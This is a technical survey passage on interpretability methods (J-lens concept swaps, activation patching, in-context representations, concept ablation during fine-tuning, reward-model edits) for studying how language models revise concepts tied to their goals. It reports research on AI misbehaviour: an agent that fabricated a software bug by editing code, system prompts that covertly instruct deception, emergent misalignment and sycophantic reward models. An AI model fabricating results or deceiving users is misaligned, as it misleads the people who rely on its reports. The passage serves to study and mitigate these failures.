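Swapping one concept for another can change some uses of the original concept and leave others alone, which is the most important result for simulating concept revision. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They set four kinds of task on each passage and, during the question, swapped the concept of the passage's language for that of another language.

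| Task on a Spanish passage | No edit | Spanish swapped for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Answer a question that depends on the language: a famous author; the word for "hello"; the currency before the euro | García Márquez; "Hola"; peseta | Victor Hugo; "Bonjour"; franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

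Across eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while answers to the other two hardly changed. The J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks, so the name's appearance did not indicate whether the model was using it.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that J-lens directions support reporting and flexible reasoning, and that more automatic processing doesn't rely on them. On this view, a model can write Spanish without using a representation of the fact that it is writing Spanish that it could also report.

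However, the swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the passage was unedited. The model could have detected the inserted French sentence while processing the passage, and it could have continued in Spanish by attending to the Spanish words. These two results therefore do not show what would happen if an edit reached every representation of the language.

Another experiment partly answers this objection, because the researchers applied the swap at every position. They gave the model text with lines of a fixed width, such as 46 characters, and changed every count in the forties to the corresponding one in the sixties. When asked for the width, the model output "65" instead of "46", and when asked for the first letter of the number, it output "S" instead of "F". But when it continued the text, it broke the lines at the same place as before. The results were similar across eleven passages.

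The line-breaking result is limited because the J-lens showed almost no numbers while the model was continuing the text, so the swap had little to exchange. The model must have been tracking the width in some other form. Here the concept was largely absent until a question required it, whereas in the language experiment it was present but had no effect on two of the tasks.

Unedited models can show a similar separation. When the researchers asked a model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, the word "python" became much more prominent in the J-lens. But the output of a separate probe for Python code, with its J-lens component removed, barely changed, though it changed a great deal for real Python code. The model could represent the idea that the code was Python while still processing it as JavaScript.

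The effect of an edit also depends on which layers it changes. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier layers of the range where J-lens readings are meaningful didn't stop the model from naming the country. But when the task was to name a country that the sentence was *not* about, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Testing only the first task would have missed this effect. Removing the same direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either task.

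People also have habits that outlast a change of mind. Someone who moves to a country where traffic drives on the left may know the rule and still look the wrong way before crossing. But a person who became convinced that a passage was French would not normally continue it in Spanish. On that task, the edited model behaves less like someone with a new belief than like someone who uses a language correctly but calls it by the wrong name.

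This is a problem for any test that relies on questions. In the diamond test, replacing diamond with sapphire might change what the model calls each stone and how it answers questions about it, without changing how it automatically sorts the stones. The reverse could also happen. An experimenter should therefore include tasks that use the concept without naming it, such as continuing a catalogue of the collection. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no general way to predict which tasks depend on J-lens directions, so experimenters have to test each task.

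### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept such as "black hole" has no vector of its own, and the vector for "black" applies equally to "black coffee". This seriously limits the study of scientific concepts, many of which have names longer than one token.

Gurnee and colleagues propose the template lens. For each word on a list, they collect passages that lead up to the word, average the activations just before it would appear, and correct for how activations generally vary. Swapping the resulting directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven made the model say that the composer of *Swan Lake* was German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names could not produce this change. But the template lens requires a list of concepts in advance, and it sometimes reads out the final answer too early.

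Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) describe an alternative called Concept Lens in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They ask a model to remember a concept, follow the request with a neutral sentence about Paris, and take the concept's direction from the activations during that sentence. To check whether this captures the whole concept, they split 500 ordinary words into fragments, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". At least 98% of the time, the J-lens vector closest to the direction derived from the fragments was the one for the correct word.

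The researchers then tested concept swaps on five open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using 1,200 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair concern the same relation but depend on different unstated concepts. For each swap, they removed the first concept's component from the activation and added the second concept's direction, at a strength they measured on the unedited second prompt. They swapped each pair both ways, which gave 2,400 trials per model.

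A swap counted as clean when the new answer was among the model's ten most likely predictions and the old answer wasn't. The table gives the percentage of clean swaps for directions based on the J-lens.

| Model | Remove old concept and add new one | Add new concept only | Remove old concept only | Add a random direction of the same size | Full replacement with template lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
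| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.9 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 9.8 |

Most of the effect of replacing a concept comes from adding the new one, though removing the old one helps eliminate the old answer. Removal alone pushed the old answer out of the top ten in more than half of trials on every model, but the new answer rarely took its place. An agent that had only lost the old concept would similarly have no basis for either answer.

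The random directions are a fair control for adding a concept because they have the same size, but they are less informative about full replacement, which also removes a concept. The template lens is a better comparison because it uses meaningful directions and carries out both steps, and it did much worse than Concept Lens. However, Gong and colleagues tested the template lens on different models and prompts from those in the Anthropic paper, so its low figures don't contradict the success with Tchaikovsky.

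A place in the top ten is an easier target than the top prediction, which the Anthropic team required, so the success rates aren't comparable. Gong and colleagues also point out that a prompt may imply an intermediate concept without the model representing it, which could explain some of the failures. Even so, researchers outside Anthropic have used J-lens directions to redirect the answers of models that anyone can download. They got similar results with the R-lens, a variant that other researchers designed to be more faithful in early layers.

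Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extend the method to models that take images as well as text. Because image tokens can greatly outnumber text tokens, Huang and Wang give image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight when averaging the Jacobians in the part of the model that processes both images and text. They report that changing a concept, such as the identity of an object in a picture, can redirect the model's answers to questions that require several steps of reasoning. The effects were generally stronger when they represented each concept with a set of related token directions instead of one, which suggests that a single token direction often captures only part of a concept.

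### Why a successful swap changes the subject

Researchers count the swap as a success when the model answers "6" instead of "8", because it is supposed to be answering about a different animal. In a concept revision, the same change would be a mistake. An agent that learned something new about spiders, such as an unexpected evolutionary relationship with ants, should still answer that the animal that spins webs has eight legs.

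Some scientific changes replace one concept with another, but the new concept seldom plays the same role as the old one. Oxygen, for example, does not play the role in burning that phlogiston was supposed to play. If an experimenter swapped the two concepts while a model was reading about Priestley's "dephlogisticated air", the phrase would come to mean air without oxygen. The model would then be wrong about the gas, which was oxygen and which the old theory had at least allowed Priestley to describe. A faithful revision would also have to change how the concept relates to burning and to air, and exchanging two coordinates does not change those relations.

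An experimenter who wants a replacement closer to the original may not be able to get one by mixing two concepts instead of exchanging them. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of the embeddings for two countries. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they were nearly always close to those for one country or the other. If the same thing happens with other concepts, a model might turn a new concept into the nearest familiar one.

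A concept swap can show that later layers use a substituted concept consistently enough to answer several questions with it. Any real revision would also have to achieve this. But J-lens vectors come from words the model already knows, and exchanging "France" for "China" gives consistent answers about China.

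## Patching in a concept that the model has revised itself

To swap one concept for another, an experimenter needs a direction for each, so the new concept has to be one the model already had. Activation patching does not need a direction for the new concept. The experimenter gives the model a text that changes how it represents a word, copies the resulting state, and patches it into a run without that text.

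### Donor, recipient, site and metric

Suppose the donor prompt is "The capital of France is" and the recipient prompt is "The capital of China is". Patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the recipient prompt and record a metric, such as the score of the token "Paris" minus the score of "Beijing".
3. Choose a site, such as the residual stream at layer 15 at the position of the country's name. A site can also be smaller, such as the output of one attention head.
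4. Run the recipient prompt again, but overwrite the state at that site with the one from the donor run. Let the later layers carry on from there, and record the metric again.

If the metric is −1 in the recipient run, 3 in the donor run and 2 after the patch, the recovery score is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it removed the whole difference between the runs. Scores can fall outside this range, and they mean little if the two runs were nearly the same before patching.

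The score depends on the metric. If "Paris" and "Beijing" are the only candidates, the same three values give "Paris" probabilities of 0.27, 0.95 and 0.88, and the recovery score rises to 0.90. Counting only the top answer would give a score of 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including at least one continuous metric that is roughly linear in the token scores, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold.

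To locate the information a model needs, researchers slightly alter a prompt so that the model answers incorrectly (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025). They then copy in states from the original run, one site at a time, to see which ones improve the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends altering the prompt by replacing tokens with similar ones, such as "France" with "China", and gives tentative evidence that some other methods push the model off-distribution.

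The donor prompt used to patch in a revised concept contains extra text, so the positions of its words no longer match those in the recipient prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, copies states only along the stretch of positions that two texts share. Here that would copy states to the wrong words, so the experimenter has to match the sites by word instead of by position.

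### Restoring a behaviour and disrupting it

An experimenter can patch in either direction. To test whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, they copy the state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not. To test whether the state is necessary, they copy the corresponding state from the run without the behaviour into the run with it.

Restoring a representation and disrupting it can give different results. Suppose a model stores the country in two places, and either one is enough to produce the capital. Restoring one of them recovers the answer completely, but disrupting one of them changes nothing. If the model needs both places, restoring just one has no effect, and disrupting either makes the answer wrong.

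A test of concept revision can restore the revision by patching the revised state into a run that lacks the discovery, or disrupt it by patching the old state into a run in which the model has read about the discovery. I expect disruption to have the smaller effect, because later layers can attend to the description of the discovery and recompute the revision.

### Patching part of a state

A whole state contains more than a concept. It also carries information about the topic, the position in the text, and perhaps the answer itself. To exchange only part of it, the experimenter chooses a subspace and copies the donor's component within that subspace:

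$$h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})$$

The rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Let the recipient state be $(1, 2, 0)$, the donor state $(6, 2, 3)$, and the subspace the single direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The donor state minus the recipient state is $(5, 0, 3)$, whose component along that direction is 3. The patched state is therefore $(1, 2, 0) + 3\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.8, 4.4, 0)$. Its component along the direction is now 5.2, the same as the donor's, and its components perpendicular to the direction are unchanged.

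Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns $R$ from examples. The experimenter writes a simple causal model of the task, in which a prompt determines a country and the country determines the answer. A donor prompt might ask for the capital of France and a recipient prompt for the language of China. A patch that exchanges only the country should make the model answer "French", whereas a patch that copies the donor's answer would produce "Paris". The search adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until exchanges give the answers that the causal model predicts, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then tests $R$ on new pairs of prompts. Because the search optimizes the output directly, it may find a subspace that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

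In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a subspace whose structure stays the same through the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1 70B, instead of optimizing for the output. The model read descriptions paired with words, such as "small, buzzing insect" with "bee", and then had to name the object in a new description. With 24 examples, it was right 88% of the time.

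The researchers then corrupted the prompt and restored only the component in the subspace. This recovered up to 91% of the lost log-probability when they had corrupted the example descriptions, 88% for the example words, and 98% for the new description. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less. When the researchers instead removed the subspace from intact runs, the probability of the right word fell to well under half at the most affected layers, but performance did not collapse. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has partly redundant routes to the answer.

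They also took the difference between two concepts in one set of examples, rotated it to fit a second set, and added it there. This shifted the model's answer from one concept to the other almost as well as a difference taken from the second set itself. So a concept's state can remain useful in a new context, at least after a suitable rotation. But the model already had the concepts of bees and clocks before it read the prompt. To produce the state of a revised concept, the donor run needs text that makes the model treat a word in a new way.

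### Words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) gave familiar words new roles. They arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid and listed the words visited on a random walk between neighbours. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the list without mentioning the grid. The model had to predict a word that was next to the last one on the grid.

As the list grew, the model's states for the words rearranged themselves into the shape of the grid. The researchers measured this with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words:

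$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Copying neighbours from earlier in the list could not explain the pattern of improvement. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other by layer 26.

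A preliminary causal test suggests that the model uses this arrangement. Park and colleagues took the state of the last word in the list and changed its three main components to match the average for another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 77% of the time on the ring and 68% on the grid. The figures were 17% and 16% with a random vector.

The model can still represent the old meaning after the rearrangement. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two components with the most variance still showed the ordinary calendar, and the scrambled order appeared in the next two. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order. Variance is therefore a poor guide to which version of a concept governs the model's predictions, and an experimenter who copies only the highest-variance components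 might copy the old version.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a more serious problem. They gave four open models the same kind of list and confirmed that the new arrangement formed in the models' states. The models predicted valid neighbours when they continued the list directly. Their predictions were much worse when the list was in a user's message and they had to answer in their own turn, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the list from the answer and the arrangement in their states was just as good.

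The models also struggled to use the arrangement for a new task. After the list, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and the models had to apply the rule to another word. Their best accuracy was around 40%, on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt gave every word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, reasoning models from 2025, did better when the words were in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

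Lepori and colleagues call a state inert if a probe can read it but the model does not use it for the task. A donor state could therefore have the right structure and still fail to change the recipient's choices. An experimenter who gets no effect should check whether the model can apply the revised concept to the same question in the donor run.

### A planning puzzle under other names

In the grid experiments, the model only had to learn which words go together. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo et al., 2026) studies a case in which a model must learn new meanings to plan. The paper uses BlocksWorld, where the model rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. A mystery version keeps the rules but replaces the names. "Attack" might mean pick up, and the goal of putting block A on top of block C becomes "Block A craves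 Block C".

The main subject was QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 96% of 300 ordinary puzzles, but about a third when the actions were called attack, succumb, overcome and feast. Results for other sets of names varied a lot.

| Names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
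| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues think that names that already belong together are harder to reinterpret. The results for gardening and legal terms fit this explanation, but the model did about as well with cooking terms as with nonsense words. Reversed meanings also seem to cause difficulty, as when "release" stands for picking up and "grasp" for putting down. When the names were random strings, the model recognized the puzzle as BlocksWorld, and the researchers excluded that set from the analysis of internal states.

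To track the change in meaning, they averaged the model's states wherever an action's name occurred in a short stretch of reasoning. They then subtracted the average over all the actions in the same set of names to isolate what was distinctive about each action. Finally, they averaged the results across the different sets of names to get one vector for each action, in which features of particular words such as "attack" or "plant" would largely cancel out.

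States for the same action became more alike across different sets of names, and the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, roughly when the model stopped examining single actions and began to build sequences of them. States for different actions became less alike. The states also became more like the naming-neutral vectors during reasoning on ordinary puzzles, so the change isn't only a response to strange names.

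The change also doesn't depend on training a model to reason. When the researchers gave QwQ's reasoning to its base model, that model's states changed in much the same way, though slightly more slowly. A reasoning model differs in that it produces the long text that causes the change.

### Putting late states into early reasoning

If the later states contain a better understanding of the puzzle, they should help a model that is still at the beginning. Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from 40 solved puzzles at around 7,000 tokens and inserted them into the reasoning for 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. They did not replace the state completely. At each action or state word they mixed the existing state with the new vector,

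$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v$$

and then scaled the result back to the original length of $h$.

For the puzzles with "attack" and "succumb", accuracy rose from 33% to 43% with vectors from the same set of names, and to 44% with naming-neutral vectors. If the target is the 96% accuracy on ordinary puzzles, a 10-point rise closes about 16% of the gap. These figures come from whichever of four layers worked best. Across all sets of names, the average gain was only about 4 points, even with the best layer chosen for each set.

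At a fixed layer the gains were smaller still. Naming-neutral vectors added 1.8 points at layer 20 and 1.4 at layer 40, and vectors from the same set of names added 1.6 at layer 20. These three results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eight combinations of layer and vector tested.

The controls make the result harder to interpret at some depths than at others:

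- **Early layers, up to about layer 10.** Random vectors also raised accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that noise weakens the misleading ordinary meanings of the words. An improvement here doesn't show that the inserted vector contains a better concept.
- **Around layer 20.** Random vectors slightly lowered average accuracy, by 0.4 points. Shuffled vectors, which give each action the vector of a different one, also did harm in the middle layers. This is the best evidence that the content of the vectors matters.
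- **From about layer 30.** Shuffled vectors unexpectedly helped again, about as much as correctly matched ones. Perhaps all the action vectors share some useful component, but then the gain doesn't depend on the right concept reaching the right word. The researchers ran this control on fewer layers and sets of names, so the pattern is tentative.

Two other experiments are closer to ordinary patching and to ablation. In one, Kharlapenko and colleagues completely replaced the model's activations on action and state words with naming-neutral vectors between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. The model solved more puzzles with the correct vectors than with shuffled ones, so it can work with vectors that contain little trace of the original names. However, it remained reasonably accurate even when every action received the same vector. It may have recovered the differences between actions from the prompt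 or earlier reasoning, which the edit did not change.

In the other, they subtracted the late vectors from the model's states. This lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled vectors, with an uncertainty of about 1.1 points. The model seems to use the revised states somewhat, but most of its ability to solve the puzzles does not depend on the part the researchers removed.

### Directions that change during a conversation

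A state taken from late in a text may not work the same way when patched in earlier, because the model's use of a direction can change as it processes the text. In steering experiments, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction just before the model's answer that predicted whether it would be "Yes". Moving along this direction with no earlier conversation pushed the model towards "Yes", as intended, but the same edit had the opposite effect at a different point in a conversation.

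They then replayed a conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. After this conversation, the same edit pushed answers to questions about chakras towards "No". In the conversation about consciousness, the edit had much the same effect before and after. So a successful test of an edit in one long conversation doesn't guarantee that it will work in another.

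Drift affects adding a direction and erasing it differently. Suppose that states have two dimensions and that, when the experimenter fits the direction, the average state for factual answers minus the average for non-factual answers is $(2, 0)$. If a conversation changes this difference to $(-2, 0)$, adding $(2, 0)$ makes an answer look less factual. An eraser that removes the first coordinate still works, because it doesn't matter which class has the higher value. But if the difference becomes $(0, 2)$, the eraser leaves the concept untouched. An experimenter should therefore check the direction, and preferably fit it again, at the point in the text where the edit will occur.

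Patching doesn't require fitting a direction, but drift is still a problem. The donor's later layers process the state with thousands of tokens of preceding context that the recipient doesn't have. The gains at layer 20 in BlocksWorld suggest that some of the content transfers to the recipient, and this mismatch in context might partly explain why the gains are small.

The donor state may also reflect a role that the model is playing. Gemma 3 27B answered 78% of questions about chakras correctly before the chakra conversation and none after it, but it still got 95% of general science questions right. A plainly fictional story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the factuality readings. When the user asked the model to review its replies and the script had it criticize them, the readings for chakra questions moved a good part of the way back.

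A patch from the middle of the chakra conversation could therefore copy role play instead of a revised concept. To check, an experimenter could take a second donor state after asking the model to step out of any role. If only the earlier state changes the recipient's behaviour, role play is the more likely explanation.

### New names for old actions

In Kharlapenko and colleagues' work, the model formed the new content of the vectors while working on the puzzles, so the researchers did not have to design it. This is an advance on swapping the directions that represent familiar words. A model that forms a concept itself can also include relations that an experimenter would not think to add, such as which actions undo each other.

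But QwQ doesn't revise a concept here, because its picture of the world doesn't change. The prompt gives all the rules, and QwQ can already solve the puzzles under their ordinary names. It has to discover that "attack" means picking up a block, whereas the agent in the diamond example discovers something about carbon. The word "attack" changes subject, from violence to lifting a block, and the action of lifting a block only gets a new name.

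The invented mineral from the discussion of splitting would allow a closer test. In both runs, the model reads a description of the mineral and an instruction to preserve it. In the donor run, it also reads a laboratory report that corrects part of the description. The experimenter takes the state of the mineral's name from the donor run before the model reads about any sample, so that the state can't contain the answers. They then copy it into the recipient run and measure the score for "keep" minus the score for "discard" on several samples. As controls, they could use the state from a run with an unrelated report of the same length, and the state of a different mineral's name from the donor run.

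In BlocksWorld, the model also doesn't have to decide what its goal means. The rules in the prompt define exactly what the odd phrase "Block A craves Block C" means, and a program checks the finished plan. The task includes no case like carbon-14, which the person who set the goal never considered. Even if the patched vectors had raised accuracy to 96%, the result would show that the model understood its instructions, but not what it would do if a discovery made them ambiguous.

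## Editing concepts that bear on a model's goals

Editing a concept in a model's goal should affect what the model chooses as well as what it says. In the diamond test, if an experimenter erases the model's concept of diamond and the model then keeps different stones, it was using the concept to choose. If the experimenter replaces the concept of diamond with that of sapphire and the model keeps the sapphires, replacing the concept is enough to redirect the choice. Neither result shows what the model would do if its concept of diamond were revised. To test that, the experimenter would have to change how the model represents diamond and check whether it still keeps the natural diamonds.

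There is good evidence that models use goal-related concepts when making choices, and that replacing such a concept can change what they choose. Researchers have hardly tested whether a model's choices still serve the thing a concept originally referred to after the model's representation of that thing changes.

### A network that looks for cheese

An early experiment of this kind used a small image-processing network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, they always placed the cheese within the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Training did little to separate the two goals, because going to the corner worked nearly as well as going to the cheese.

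In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network's moves on "decision squares", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. Over about 5,000 mazes, three distances, including the one from the decision square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate.

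About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels. The researchers found by eye that the active cells in 11 of these channels marked the cheese's position. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location.

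The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every reachable square in turn, and averaged the probability of each correct step. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

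Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the corner strengthened the network's tendency to go there, while subtracting it did nothing. An experimenter who tests an edit in only one direction could therefore wrongly conclude that the concept plays no part in the choice.

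These edits changed where the network located the cheese but not what counted as cheese. The equivalent in the diamond test would be convincing the model that the diamonds are in a different drawer. The experiment could show whether a model opens the wrong drawer, but not whether it opens the right drawer and throws away the natural diamonds.

### Repeat or switch

An experimenter can also edit a language model's plan. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a history of choices between A and B that ended with A. They told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Claude chose A when given the happy prompt and B when given the sad one. Although both prompts mentioned both strategies, the Jacobian lens mostly showed words such as "repeat"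 and "continuation" for the happy prompt, and "switch" and "change" for the sad one.

The researchers replaced each prompt's strategy directions with those of the other prompt. Both choices reversed, so the happy prompt now gave B and the sad prompt gave A. This directly shows that replacing a concept can change a choice, but only for a single pair of prompts, with no success rate. The paper's success rates for swaps come from factual questions, and strategies may not be equally easy to swap.

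Repeating a choice and switching to another are means to an end. After the edit, the model repeated a choice even though it had just read that this choice had made it sad, and the aim of getting a better outcome had not changed. A similar edit in the diamond test might make a model clean the stones with something that destroys them, but it would not help establish which stones the model classifies as diamonds.

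### Honesty that training put in

Gurnee and colleagues also used a method called counterfactual reflection training to add concepts that bear on a model's conduct. They took ten thousand tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed, stopped each one at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it answer with a reflection on the task. They then deleted the principles and trained the model to give the same reflection without them. They trained the model only on the reflections, not on its conduct in the tasks.

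They evaluated the result on two benchmarks without asking the model to reflect. In one, the model has to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that failed to find a software bug and fabricated one by editing the code. In the other, a system prompt gives the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees, and a user asks an innocent question. Another language model scored the responses from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (full deception).

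After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the Jacobian lens while the model was still reading these prompts. In both the original and the trained model, the researchers ablated the directions for 176 such words on the fabrication benchmark and 63 on the deception benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Score without ablation | Score with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
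| Fabricated bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bug | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deceptive role | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

With the fabricated bug, ablating these directions reduced the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the improvement depended on them. The evidence from the deceptive roles is weaker. Ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's by 0.10, so the gap fell only from 0.33 to 0.25 and most of the trained model's advantage remained.

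Comparing the two models is also an imperfect control, because the directions are more active in the trained model, so removing them is a larger edit there. Removing equally active but unrelated directions from the trained model would be a better control.

The fabrication benchmark compares the model's report with what happened, which a test of concept revision also needs to do. It could therefore catch a model that follows the word "honest" rather than the concept, for example by repeating the word in its report while presenting the bug as real. But the training strengthened the concept of honesty and the ablation weakened it, and neither was meant to revise it. A revision would be something like learning that a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, after which an honest model should write different reports.

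### Removing a concept while the model learns

Researchers can also edit a concept during training to influence which goal the model learns. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a concept's representation while the model trains on new data. If the data fit two lessons and one depends on the missing concept, the model should learn the other. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a related method that instead steers the model towards the unwanted concept during training. The steering already puts the concept into the model's responses, so training doesn't push the model to produce more of it.

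A common test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice or insecure code, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The financial examples, for instance, fit both the lesson "give bad financial advice" and the lesson "be the sort of character who gives bad advice about everything".

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for that character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. The differences between the model's internal states defined a small subspace, and Nadaf removed each state's component in that subspace throughout fine-tuning.

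The edit reduced the fine-tuned model's broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and made its answers more coherent. Removing a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. When the subspace removed by the edit was added to a model that hadn't had the bad training, up to 45.4% of that model's answers were misaligned.

However, the edit also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The result can't show that the model learned the narrow lesson instead of the broad one, because it seems to have learned neither. Nadaf is the sole author and tested only one model.

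In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad financial advice, while the model still learned to give such advice. They selected 20 sparse-autoencoder latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model if these latents moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. A moderate penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21%, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as often. A much stronger penalty cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Penalizing random latents, or latents chosen only because fine-tuning had changed them most, worked less well or not at all.

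With longer training, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. The researchers could remove it again by copying the original model's state into the penalized layer as the model wrote each token. They also found new latents in that layer that could produce the same behaviour. The model had apparently learned to produce it through directions that the penalty did not cover. An experimenter who removes a concept during training should therefore search for a replacement afterwards, as well as checking that the old direction is still inactive.

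These methods could help with one part of the diamond test. If all the diamonds in the training data have the label "diamond", suppressing the label's representation during training might make the model learn a goal about the stone instead of the word. But this shapes a goal as it forms, while an ontological crisis happens to an agent that already has a goal.

### A goal in the form of a vector

A reward model scores the answers of another language model during training, so it contains an unusually explicit version of a goal. Its last step turns a state $h$ into a score:

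$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Reward models can prefer long or confident answers to correct ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, reduce such preferences by editing $w$. They estimate a direction $C$ along which the states vary with an attribute such as length, then subtract some of the component of $w$ along it. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the edit is

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

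Suppose the two coordinates of $h$ measure correctness and length. A long, poor answer has state $(1, 6)$ and a short, good one has state $(3, 1)$. With $w = (1, 0.5)$, they score 4 and 3.5, so the poor answer ranks higher. If $C = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the edited vector is $(1, 0)$, the scores become 1 and 3, and the good answer ranks higher.

Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a test of resistance to such biases, from 52.5% to 60.8%. The gain averaged 18 percentage points on pairs of answers in which style and human preference conflict. Two small language models that Liu and colleagues trained with an edited reward model became less verbose and less sycophantic, and a separate judge found their answers about as good.

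For a reward model, length is a little like the label on a diamond, because it often accompanies what people want but isn't what they want. These edits can therefore shift a preference away from a feature like this and towards what people want. They do so by changing the goal while the states it applies to stay the same, which is the reverse of what happens in an ontological crisis.

An experimenter also can't choose where to edit a reward model just by reading each component's direct contribution to the score. *reward-lens* compared these contributions with the effects of patching the same components in two reward models. The rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, so the components with the largest direct contributions were not reliably the ones with the largest patching effects.

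### Instructions that the model reads again

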